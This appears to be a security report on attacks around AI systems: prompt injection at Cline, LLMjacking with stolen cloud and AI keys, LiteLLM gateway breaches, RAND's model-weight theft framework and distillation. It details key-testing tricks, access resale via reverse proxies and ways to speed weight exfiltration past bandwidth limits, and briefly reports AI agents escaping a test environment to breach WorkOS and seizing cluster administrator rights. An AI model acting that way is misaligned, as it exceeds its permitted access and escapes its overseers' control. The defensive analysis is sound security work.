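At Cline, the attacker probably got in through instructions in a bug report that the model followed. The attacker got furthest by stealing the nightly release job's npm token, which could publish production releases and still worked after Cline thought it had replaced it. They used the token to publish a release that installed an unwanted program on users' machines. Replacing the extension-store tokens protected users of Cline's editor extensions. Cline could have blocked the attacker's route by denying the sorting job a command line or by building releases without the shared cache. Revoking the right npm token on 9 February would have prevented the release.

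## LLMjacking: stolen cloud credentials used to run models

In LLMjacking, an attacker steals a cloud credential or a key to an AI company's service, checks which models it can call, and then uses the access or sells it. The access can be worth money because the best models are expensive to use and the account's owner pays.

### How a thief tests and resells a key

The cloud security company Sysdig gave the crime its name in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who got into a server through an old flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and found cloud credentials there. They then tried to use the credentials to run Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several companies.

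The attackers had a script that could check keys for ten AI services. On Bedrock, it sent a request with a deliberate mistake. If the key could run the model, Bedrock returned an error about the mistake; otherwise, it denied access. The attackers also checked whether the account was saving prompts and answers, which AWS does only if the customer turns it on.

A thief can sell access through a reverse proxy, a server that forwards each customer's request to one of the stolen accounts using that account's key. Customers never see the keys, and if an owner revokes one, the thief can switch to another.

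Brucato estimated that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day. AI companies charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text, not a credential. At the time, Bedrock let a customer process up to 500,000 Claude 2 tokens a minute, or 30 million an hour, at an average of $16 per million. That comes to $480 an hour in one region, or $46,080 a day in four. Brucato meant this as a worst case, in which the thief runs at the limit in all four regions around the clock, but some victims have since lost more.

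### From stolen keys to a $60 subscription

In August 2024, hijackers made about 75,000 successful model calls in 48 hours, apparently mostly for a website where people role-play with AI characters. Wiz reports that AWS responded that October by changing its quarantine policy for compromised keys to also block Bedrock.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a similar business in December 2024. Two months later it named four defendants, who were in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network it calls Storm-2139 found customers' credentials in public sources and used them to get into AI services. They then altered what the services would do and resold access, with instructions for making harmful content such as sexual images of celebrities. The owner of a stolen key may therefore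 have to account for illegal images made with it, as well as pay for the usage.

Techzine describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which three connected groups divided the work of finding exposed AI services, checking them and selling access to them. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations of such thefts. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that one service in that study ran up almost $1 million in charges for a single victim while selling unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. The seller would need about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to bring in that much, so it probably earned far less than the victim lost. But a seller who doesn't pay for the models can profit at almost any price. Smith's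 *AI Token Jacking* describes a Unit 42 case that also cost nearly $1 million. Neither account names the victim, so both may describe the same one.

### WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev

*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reports that at least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents in October 2026. Such platforms often run their customers' software and store the keys it needs. The public reports describe attackers searching the stored environment variables for AI credentials. Two of the companies, OpenCode and CommandCode, blamed attempts at distillation, training one model on another's answers. Distillation can take an enormous number of calls, so it adds to the demand for stolen access.

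In early November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped three breaches under a summary about stolen AI access tokens and AI-assisted hacking tools. Only one of the three has been publicly linked to stolen AI credentials.

On 30 October, Northflank, which hosts applications and databases, told customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all their environment variables. It said users had reported unauthorised use of AI keys stored on the platform. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) notes that Northflank had not said how the attackers got in or how many customers they affected. Northflank's engineers made their first network fix 19 minutes after an alert from Wiz, but this could not protect keys the attackers had already copied.

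The intruder at WorkOS, which sells login software, was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. It got into an internal sales tool that was open to the internet and accepted a weak credential. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) says the breach affected only sales and support data, such as contact details and call summaries, and lists no AI credentials. The researcher reported deleting the data. This was not LLMjacking, but Arghire could not have known that because WorkOS published its findings two days later.

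Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for developers, disclosed its breach on 1 November. Read and McCarthy added it to their list the next day but noted that the company had not shared technical details. Its inclusion therefore doesn't show that anyone stole AI keys there.

### More than 50,000 credentials in ten days

The evidence is stronger for a campaign later in November. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* reports that an attacker took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims and compromised systems associated with more than 400 organisations. The credentials include cloud keys, database passwords and keys to cryptocurrency exchanges, though Fadilpašić (2026) calls them logins in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*. The main run lasted from 9 to 19 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026).

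The attacker exploited React2Shell, a year-old flaw in software behind many websites. When a website gets a new security certificate, its address appears in public logs. The attacker's program checked six of these logs every three minutes, so it could attack a vulnerable site within minutes of the site's launch. Owners who later fixed the flaw still had to replace their stolen credentials and remove a login key the attacker had added to their servers.

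IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports that the attacker tested stolen keys against about ten AI providers and used stolen login tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run models on victims' subscriptions. If a stolen AWS account lacked access to Anthropic's models, a script submitted the form to request access. The campaign therefore included LLMjacking, but the figure of 50,000 covers all types of credentials, not just AI keys. The attacker also used stolen cloud accounts to scan for new victims, so earlier victims paid for part of the campaign.

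### What a thief can spend before an alert

Read and McCarthy traced two stolen AWS keys to one of the October breaches. Somebody tested both keys within 30 minutes of the theft and then made between 14 and 120 calls a day on them, apparently to check that they still worked. Four days after the first test, the thief tried one key on a long list of models, and a few hours later began using it in bulk. The thief made about 800,000 calls over the next 30 hours, about 90% of them successful, before someone shut the key off.

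Suppose somebody steals the insurer's Bedrock key, and the insurer has a spending alert that runs once a day. The example below assumes that the thief makes calls as fast as in the case above. It also assumes the average cost per call from two Wiz cases reported by Bot Mutiny, in which thieves made about 2.5 million Bedrock calls costing about $100,000.

- Usage rate (assumed): 800,000 calls ÷ 30 hours = about 26,700 calls an hour
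- Price: $100,000 ÷ 2.5 million calls = 4 cents a call
- Cost: 26,700 calls × 4 cents = about $1,070 an hour

If the thief starts just after the daily check, the bill reaches about $25,600 before the alert, and the average for a random start time is half that. Each hour of delay in the billing data adds another $1,070. The average price covers a mix of cheap and expensive models, so a company that knows which models its key can call should multiply the tokens per hour by the list price of those models, as Brucato did.

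Sugue describes a faster theft, with more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. At 4 cents a call, that rate would cost over $2,500 an hour, or $60,000 in the 24 hours between daily alerts. In some cases in Google's study, charges passed $100,000 in a day.

### Why a model gateway concentrates the risk

Suppose the insurer has twelve programs that use models from four AI companies. Without a gateway, each program holds its own provider keys, and an intruder in one program gets only those. If a gateway holds the provider keys instead, each program needs only a gateway key, which the insurer can limit to certain models and a monthly budget. A break-in at one program then does less damage, but an intruder in the gateway can get the keys for all four companies. Microsoft (2026) calls systems like these some of the most powerful components in a company's AI infrastructure, and reports that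 intruders seeking credentials and computing power attacked a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI systems.

In April 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM's gateway, CVE-2026-42208, within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media. The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which text from a request becomes part of a database command. An attacker without a valid key could read and change the gateway's database, which held API keys, AI provider credentials and request-routing settings. One security executive told SC Media that a gateway also holds prompts and responses, which can contain company secrets and employees' private data.

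The attackers immediately targeted the API keys and provider credentials, which suggests that they knew how LiteLLM stored them. In March and October, other attackers reached such keys by tampering with LiteLLM's releases, but they had to wait for companies to install a malicious version. The attackers who used the database flaw could directly attack any vulnerable gateway they could reach. SC Media names no organisation that lost keys this way, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

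Companies that couldn't update immediately could close the route by turning off the gateway's error logs, through which the attacker's text reached the database. Doing so would also have left investigators with less evidence.

Later attackers kept looking for the same keys. Wiz ran decoy AI servers for 90 days, and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that intruders searched the memory of running LiteLLM gateways for the master key and listed the available models. Others used a different LiteLLM flaw to install cryptocurrency miners, so some gateway attackers just want the computing power.

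### LLMjacking in ATT&CK and ATLAS

The table pairs each step with the closest ATT&CK technique and a sign that the account's owner might see.

| What the thief does | ATT&CK technique | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reads keys stored on a server | Unsecured Credentials | None, if the server belongs to another company |
| Tests a cloud key | Valid Accounts: Cloud Accounts | One call from an unfamiliar address |
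| Lists models and usage limits | Cloud Service Discovery | Calls to many models within minutes |
| Turns off prompt logging | Disable or Modify Cloud Logs | A change to the logging settings |
| Runs models in a region the company doesn't use | Unused/Unsupported Cloud Regions | Any model call from that region |
| Uses or resells the access | Resource Hijacking: Cloud Service Hijacking | A jump in calls and charges |

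PromptRiskDB reproduces the ATLAS case study of the 2024 attack that Sysdig found. The case study lists the reverse proxy under Resource Development and the victim's bill under Impact. The thieves gained access without manipulating a model. They only needed to call it as a paying customer would, which ATLAS covers in its AI Model Access tactic.

### Defences and their limits

Short-lived credentials would have helped in the case Read and McCarthy describe. The thief waited four days before using the key heavily, and a role session of at most twelve hours would have expired by then. But an intruder who is still on the server can request new credentials, and the React2Keys attacker stole temporary AWS credentials too. Keys from AI companies also often work until somebody revokes them.

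The owner can also restrict which networks a key can be used from. The breached platform had been using both stolen keys heavily, while the thief first tested them from a home internet address. A rule that accepted the keys only from the platform's own network would have blocked that test, but it would not have stopped a thief working from inside the platform.

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody is awake to read an alert. At $1,070 an hour, a cap of $500 a day would stop the thief after about 28 minutes. It would also stop the insurer's own claims model until somebody raised the cap or the next day began, so an attacker could use it to shut the service down. The insurer could limit this risk by giving each program its own cap, but it would still need one for the whole account. Sugue describes a thief who kept creating and deleting service accounts while watching the victim's billing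 page, and separate caps on those accounts might never have triggered an alarm.

Logging prompts and answers shows what a thief did with a model and may deter some thieves. Brucato found that the makers of one popular reverse proxy said it would not use AWS keys from accounts with this logging turned on. Other attackers try to turn the logging off, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, so the people and programs that call models should not have permission to change it. The logs also contain whatever staff type into the models, so they need to be protected as sensitive data.

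Companies can block access to models and regions they don't use. The key in Read and McCarthy's case allowed calls that AWS could route to many regions, and the thief sent all the bulk traffic that way. Because this spread the load, Bedrock's usage limits blocked only about 6% of the calls. If the key had worked only in one region and with one inexpensive model, the thief would have hit the limits sooner and each call would have cost the owner less.

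A company that has never used Bedrock needs these rules too. In several incidents in Google's study, the attackers turned on AI services that the victim had never activated. Brucato considers the request form for new models only a minor obstacle, and the React2Keys script filled it in automatically. The company therefore has to block unused models with a rule that the stolen identity can't change, such as a policy that covers its whole AWS organisation.

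Blocking Bedrock completely still leaves intruders other ways to run models at the owner's expense. Sysdig describes an intruder who moved through 19 AWS identities, used Bedrock, and started machines with AI chips to train models. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects a group linked to China of running a downloadable model inside victims' clouds, where no AI company could monitor it. Companies therefore need to limit the machines an account can rent as well as the models it can call.

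LLMjacking supports the claim that the model is often not the weakest point. It is more direct evidence than the theft of files at Hugging Face, because the attackers wanted to use the models and still targeted credentials. Storm-2139 is a partial exception, since its members also had to get around the AI services' safeguards once they had access. LLMjacking can't show how often attackers choose to steal credentials rather than trick the model, though, because it involves unauthorised access by definition.

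In the case that Read and McCarthy followed most closely, the thief got in through a breached AI platform that used the victim's AWS key. The attack went furthest with that key because its policy allowed calls in many regions. The thief made about 720,000 successful model calls, billed to the key's owner. Bedrock's usage limits barely slowed the theft, which ended only when the key was disabled. A short-lived credential, or a rule that accepted the key only from the platform's network, would probably have prevented the large-scale use.

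## RAND's threat model for stealing model weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run it on their own machines for as long as they like, whereas an LLMjacking thief loses access when the owner cancels the key. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines how attackers might steal the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the best of its time. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The researchers borrowed ideas from ATT&CK and ATLAS but built their own structure around this one asset. They also estimated which attackers could carry out each attack, which MITRE's catalogues don't do.

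### Thirty-eight ways to get closer to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploit a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Use a key that a developer left in public code |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Forge login tokens |
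| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Find a forgotten copy with weaker protection |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Train an imitation on the model's answers |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Carry data out of an offline network on a USB stick |
| Physical access | 7 | Pose as a cleaner to get to a server |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tamper with open-source code the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribe an employee |

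Of the 38 vectors, 20 concern identity and access, supply, or people. Eleven concern identity and access: four on credentials, four on access control and three on bypassing access control. Four concern the supply of software and equipment, counting the AI-specific vector for tampering with machine learning tools. Five concern people.

Only three vectors work through the model's interface. An attacker can work out the weights from the model's answers, train an imitation on those answers, or write a prompt that makes the model run code. The experts' opinions on working out the weights from answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers had already recovered one part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, through ordinary paid access.

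The count gives some support to the claim that the model is often not the weakest point, but only for theft of the weights. RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection because they seldom help a thief steal them. The totals also depend on how finely RAND divided each category. For example, an armed break-in and a military takeover count as two vectors, although few companies will face either.

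### Five attackers and five levels of security

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and defines a security level for each class. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 should also have all the measures from levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and people who attack targets indiscriminately | A second login factor, minimal permissions |
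| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Security keys, monitoring of every copy of the weights |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by more than one person, interfaces that make copying difficult |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers |

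The researchers scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They generally assigned a defence against a vector to the lowest level whose matching attackers could use that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the first three classes but higher for state attackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals could leave those eight open without noticing.

RAND also asks for independent layers of security: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. The October attack on LiteLLM showed why the layers have to be independent, because one owner's token could switch off several controls. Strong defences in one category also don't make up for a gap in another, as the two routes in the insurer's attack graph show.

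The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company has to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

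All five classes describe people. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents became administrators of one of its clusters, so AI companies now also have to consider what their models could do as insiders.

### From a stolen login to a copied model

Suppose a thief wants the weights of a large model and starts by tricking a researcher at the company that made it. The table lists the steps of the theft and the defence that RAND assigns to each.

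| What the thief does | RAND's defence | Level | How the thief might still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishes the researcher's password and login code | Physical security keys | 2 | Take over a computer that is already logged in |
| Looks for stronger credentials | Minimal permissions for every account | 1 | Find an account that somebody forgot to restrict |
| Asks to download the weights as the researcher | Approval by another person | 3 | Steal a second identity |
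| Takes over a serving machine and reads its memory | Confidential computing | 4 | Exploit a flaw in the chip or the approved program |
| Sends the file to an outside server | Hardware limits on output | 4 | Compress the file, or take longer |

Ordinary login codes are a weak defence at the first step. RAND cites a $400-a-month phishing service that can get around them. A security key is harder to phish because it checks the address of the website requesting the login.

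The thief may also avoid the third step by finding another copy. Training leaves behind intermediate versions of a model, and researchers forget to delete temporary copies. RAND therefore wants companies to monitor copies at level 2 and keep all the weights in centrally managed storage at level 3, where even people with permission to use the weights can do so only through software designed to prevent copying. Most of them lose little, since a researcher can usually run or adjust a model without downloading it.

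Confidential computing, the defence at the fourth step, protects weights while a machine is using them. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or on the network, but a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. In confidential computing, the hardware protects the running program's memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. The hardware also produces signed evidence of which program is running, and the owner of the weights releases the decryption key only to an approved program. Without this protection, AI chips can leak data. LeftoverLocals, a flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2024, let a malicious program read another program's data from a graphics chip's memory.

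RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Confidential computing doesn't help if the approved program itself outputs the weights.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

However a thief reaches the weights, they still have to get the file out. The transfer time over a network is the file size divided by the connection speed. One trillion parameters (individual weights) at one byte each take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Transferring them takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second, and 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days, at 10 megabits per second.

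Thieves can shorten this by storing each weight less precisely. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how much this helps. A thief only has to unpack the file once, so can use compression that is too slow for everyday use. The table assumes compression from eight bits per weight to two or one.

| Bits per weight | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
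|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 2 | 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 1 | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |

The compressed model may give somewhat worse answers, but a thief may not mind.

Splitting the copy across several channels speeds up the theft only if the limit applies to each channel separately. With ten accounts that can each send 10 megabits per second, a thief could move the full terabyte in about 22 hours and the two-bit version in under six. If the company limits the total traffic leaving the environment, ten channels are no faster than one, but splitting the file could still hide the theft from monitoring that checks each account on its own.

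A limit therefore gives somebody more time to notice the theft. Nine days may not be enough, since LiteLLM's October attacker published the malicious release eleven days after stealing the owner's token. If the weights were compressed to two bits, the theft would take about as long as OpenAI's agents were active at Hugging Face before the security team shut them out.

The limit must also leave enough bandwidth for customers. At roughly four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second carries about 310,000 tokens a second. That serves about 6,000 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second, not counting images or technical overhead. A company with a hundred times as many simultaneous users would need a gigabit per second, which would cut the time needed to steal an uncompressed model back to 2.2 hours. This conflict explains much of the heated debate among RAND's experts. Some considered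 output limits extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin legitimate use.

Compressing customers' traffic would allow a tighter limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses much better than weights do. If a company compressed its outgoing text to a tenth of its size, it could cut the limit to a tenth and still serve the same customers, and stealing the weights would take ten times as long. For the most capable models, the paper suggests a stricter arrangement in which the model only answers questions from a weaker model, using very few bits, and the weaker model writes the full text.

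*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns RAND's highest level into detailed requirements, requires hardware-enforced limits on the data leaving the isolated environment that holds the weights. These limits still work if a thief hides pieces of the model inside normal answers and every other alarm fails. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can sit inside the same environment, so their traffic never crosses the boundary.

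The standard also states that such limits assume the model is much larger than the output it has to send. The insurer's claims model probably doesn't meet that assumption. If it had a billion parameters at one byte each, a thief could send it out in about 13 minutes even at 10 megabits per second. The adapters that researchers copied through a default identity on Vertex AI were also much smaller than whole models. Network limits also can't stop an employee from carrying weights out on a disk, so RAND bans personal devices near the weights from level 4.

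The compression study suggests defences that don't depend on the network. Developers could make weights harder to compress, or add a watermark, which would help investigators identify a stolen copy but wouldn't prevent the theft.

### What AI companies have adopted

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, including two-person approval for access to weights, a rule that staff computers run only approved programs, and "preliminary" limits on outbound traffic from the environments where weights reside. In an accompanying report, Anthropic said the controls were aimed at non-state attackers and predicted that the first version would almost certainly have faults.

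Of these measures, two-person approval belongs to RAND's level 3, while hardware limits on output and the strict use of approved software belong to level 4. A company can adopt some level 4 measures and still be below level 4, or even level 3, because it lacks other measures those levels require.

The list of approved addresses in OpenAI's 2024 research environment restricts where data can go. A bandwidth limit restricts how much data can leave, so it still constrains a thief who misuses an approved address. There is less evidence that companies have deployed confidential computing for their largest models. In 2024, OpenAI said the industry should develop it for AI chips.

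In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below RAND's level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, according to its article carried by the Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, shortens the finding to "below" level 3, a stronger claim than the two people reportedly made.

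Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, because outsiders can't easily check whether a company enforces its rules or keeps track of every copy of the weights.

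It is harder to dispute that the companies fall short of level 4. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report excluded sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, from the scope of the company's current safeguards. The report added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet meet the standard needed to defend against them. By RAND's definitions, these companies are defending against criminals, although states may want their model weights.

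RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in 2026, applies the same method to the ideas and techniques that make models better, and lists 44 attack vectors and five further security levels. Such an insight may be in code, a chat message or a researcher's head, and somebody can pass it on in a short conversation. Limits on outbound traffic are almost useless because the information is so small. RAND still considers the problem manageable and thinks most frontier developers may already have many of the measures for the lower levels.

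### Copying a model through its answers

A rival may not need to steal a model's weights if it can distil the model by training its own on the answers. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the method also works on a competitor's. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, explains that such campaigns try to capture how a model reasons as well as what it answers. Anthropic accused labs including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude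 was misused for surveillance and weapons*. China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

Distillation can cost far less than building a model or breaking into a company. Brucato's 2024 estimate of LLMjacking losses uses an average price of $16 per million tokens, at which a billion tokens would cost $16,000. RAND quotes reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone distilling a model also has to pay for training, but doesn't have to get past security keys, a second approver or a limit on outbound traffic.

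Defenders can try to block accounts that ask suspiciously many questions. RAND's level 3 caps how much anyone can use a model with the same credentials, though an attacker can spread the questions among many accounts. RAND also warns that an attacker with a stolen employee login might be able to reset a customer's usage counter. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, identifies a harder problem, which is that a developer can buy other people's conversations with a model. The model's owner then has no account to block, because the buyer never contacts the owner.

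An attacker might still steal the weights because they are the complete model. A distilled model learns only what the collected answers reveal, and those answers came from a model with its safeguards on. Someone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and the original developer can't monitor or stop them. According to RAND, the thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, and may be able to work out some of the architecture from the weights. The thief can also take an unreleased model, which outsiders can't query.

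So which method is cheaper depends on what the attacker wants. A company that wants a competitive product may reasonably prefer distillation, while a state that wants a model's most dangerous abilities has more reason to steal the weights. Distillation also counts against the claim that the model is often not the weakest point, because the attacker gets the model's abilities through its ordinary answers. Stolen or fake accounts can make this easier, but narrower permissions inside the company wouldn't prevent it.

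### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an intruder has stolen a frontier model's weights from its developer. RAND counts one or arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, somebody passed them on, and the developer could not get them back once they were public.

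An incident at Anthropic shows how someone can misuse a model without obtaining its weights. In 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access remained available for several weeks, but that nobody took weights. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, but this would not have helped if the contractors had already copied the weights.

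The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so the outgoing traffic may be the only sign of theft the owner could notice.

In the theft traced above, the thief enters with a researcher's phished login, gets furthest by controlling a serving machine, and takes a complete copy of the weights. A security key would probably have stopped the phishing. If it had failed, confidential computing could have kept the weights unreadable, and a hardware limit on all outgoing traffic would have given the company hours or days to catch the thief, depending on the limit and how much the weights were compressed.

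## How far the cases represent attacks on AI systems in general

Seven cases can't show how often the weakest point lies outside the model, especially since they were chosen because infrastructure played a part in them. Surveys, counts of leaked credentials and the records of professional testers cover far more organisations, but none of them directly measures which route attackers prefer.

### A rule for counting attacks

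Counting the attacks that bypass the model requires a rule for where an attack begins. If it begins with the attacker's first action, almost every attack counts as conventional. Even an attacker who tricked Cline's sorting model would have needed an ordinary GitHub account first.

A better rule is to classify each attack by the first step that gave the attacker unauthorised access. If that step would also have worked on ordinary software, the attack counts as conventional. The rule excludes demonstrations by researchers.

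Five of the seven cases involve real attacks. By this rule, four began conventionally: the break-in at Hugging Face, the two compromises of LiteLLM, and LLMjacking. Cline is the exception if the thief got in by prompt injection, which is probable but unproven. These five aren't a random sample of attacks on AI systems, and two of them hit the same company. Even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such attacks that begin conventionally would run from 28% to 99%.

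MITRE's ATLAS has more cases, but the collection depends on what people submit. Trend Micro says its 2025 submission was the first in ATLAS to document an attack on AI infrastructure through the cloud and containers, and that ATLAS had accepted only 31 cases since 2020. If so, a count made a year earlier would have included nothing like the attack on Hugging Face, even if criminals were already carrying out such attacks. ATLAS also includes research demonstrations as well as crimes, so a share calculated from the whole collection would partly reflect what interests researchers rather than what attackers find useful.

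Studies that map incidents to ATLAS are more useful for choosing defences than for estimating how common attacks are. For example, the OpenClaw investigation that Sundar describes can help the agent's users decide what to block first, but it doesn't measure how often the attacks happen.

### What 602 breached organisations reported

The largest relevant survey is IBM's annual study of the cost of data breaches, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research company, studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of them had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, compared with 13% in the previous year's survey. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations and compromised APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another), applications or plug-ins.

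These figures give the claim some support. If each organisation named only one cause, at least 54% of the breaches came from weaknesses around the model. If organisations could name several, the two groups may overlap, and the combined share could be as low as 27%. The category of APIs, applications and plug-ins is also ambiguous, because an attacker might use a compromised plug-in to feed instructions to a model. Since every organisation in the survey had suffered some kind of breach, the 20% doesn't apply to companies in general.

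IBM's best-known finding is that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. This number means little without knowing how many other organisations lacked them too. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of all the organisations used access controls on AI models and data. The two figures allow a rough comparison, taking the share with an AI-related breach as 20%:

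- With controls: about 241 organisations, of which about 10 had an AI-related breach, or 4%
- Without controls: about 361 organisations, of which about 110 had one, or 30%

The difference is large, but it probably overstates how much the controls help. An organisation that has just suffered an AI-related breach is likely to judge its controls harshly, and IBM may have set different standards in its two questions. Organisations with good AI controls may also be more careful about everything else.

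In the survey, however, the most expensive incidents involving AI were attacks through the model. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million on average, and prompt injection cost $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. A company that ignored these attacks because they were less common could therefore overlook its most expensive incidents.

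The survey also misses some of the most serious cases. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), it covered breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records. The theft of a model's weights might not involve any customer records, so it would fall outside this range.

### Keys that AI companies leave in public

Wiz's 2025 *Exposure Report* examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Of those with a presence on GitHub, 65% had leaked at least one secret that Wiz verified. Besides the companies' main repositories, Wiz searched old versions of code, deleted copies, pipeline logs and employees' personal projects. An ordinary scan would probably have found less, but a determined attacker could search the same places.

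One leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models, and anyone who found it could have reached them without querying any of them. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn the companies it studied either failed to reach the company or got no reply.

However, the 65% counts companies with at least one leak, and models do worse by that standard. In Dziemian and colleagues' public contest, even the model hardest to trick failed in 0.5% of attempts, so every model had at least one known weakness. Wiz found no leak at about a third of the companies. Whether a weakness exists is a poor measure of which point is weakest, because an attacker cares more about how hard a weakness is to find and what it gives access to.

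GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers all public code on GitHub, not just code from AI companies. It counts 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, up 34% from 2024. But commits (saved changes to code) rose by 43%, so leaks per commit fell by about 6%. The total still matters to defenders because attackers can search all public code with automated tools.

Leaked secrets for AI services grew faster than leaked secrets overall. According to a summary by Briefly, there were 1,275,105 in 2025, up 81%, though they still made up less than 5% of all leaked secrets. The summary also reports that 32.2% of internal repositories contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. An intruder who gets into a company's private code is therefore more likely to find another credential there than in its public code.

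Many leaked keys keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. LiteLLM's master key, which an attacker used 136 days after the company published it, was therefore not unusual in still working. These counts measure opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks.

### Simple attacks and attacks that avoid the model

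*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, made a related argument before companies began connecting language models to their systems. It compared academic research on attacking models with what attackers did in practice. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would affect a model's output, so an attacker can use it to find the change most likely to mislead the model. The paper argued that real attackers usually rely on methods that take less effort. For example, criminals got past a commercial detector of phishing pages by blurring or cropping company logos.

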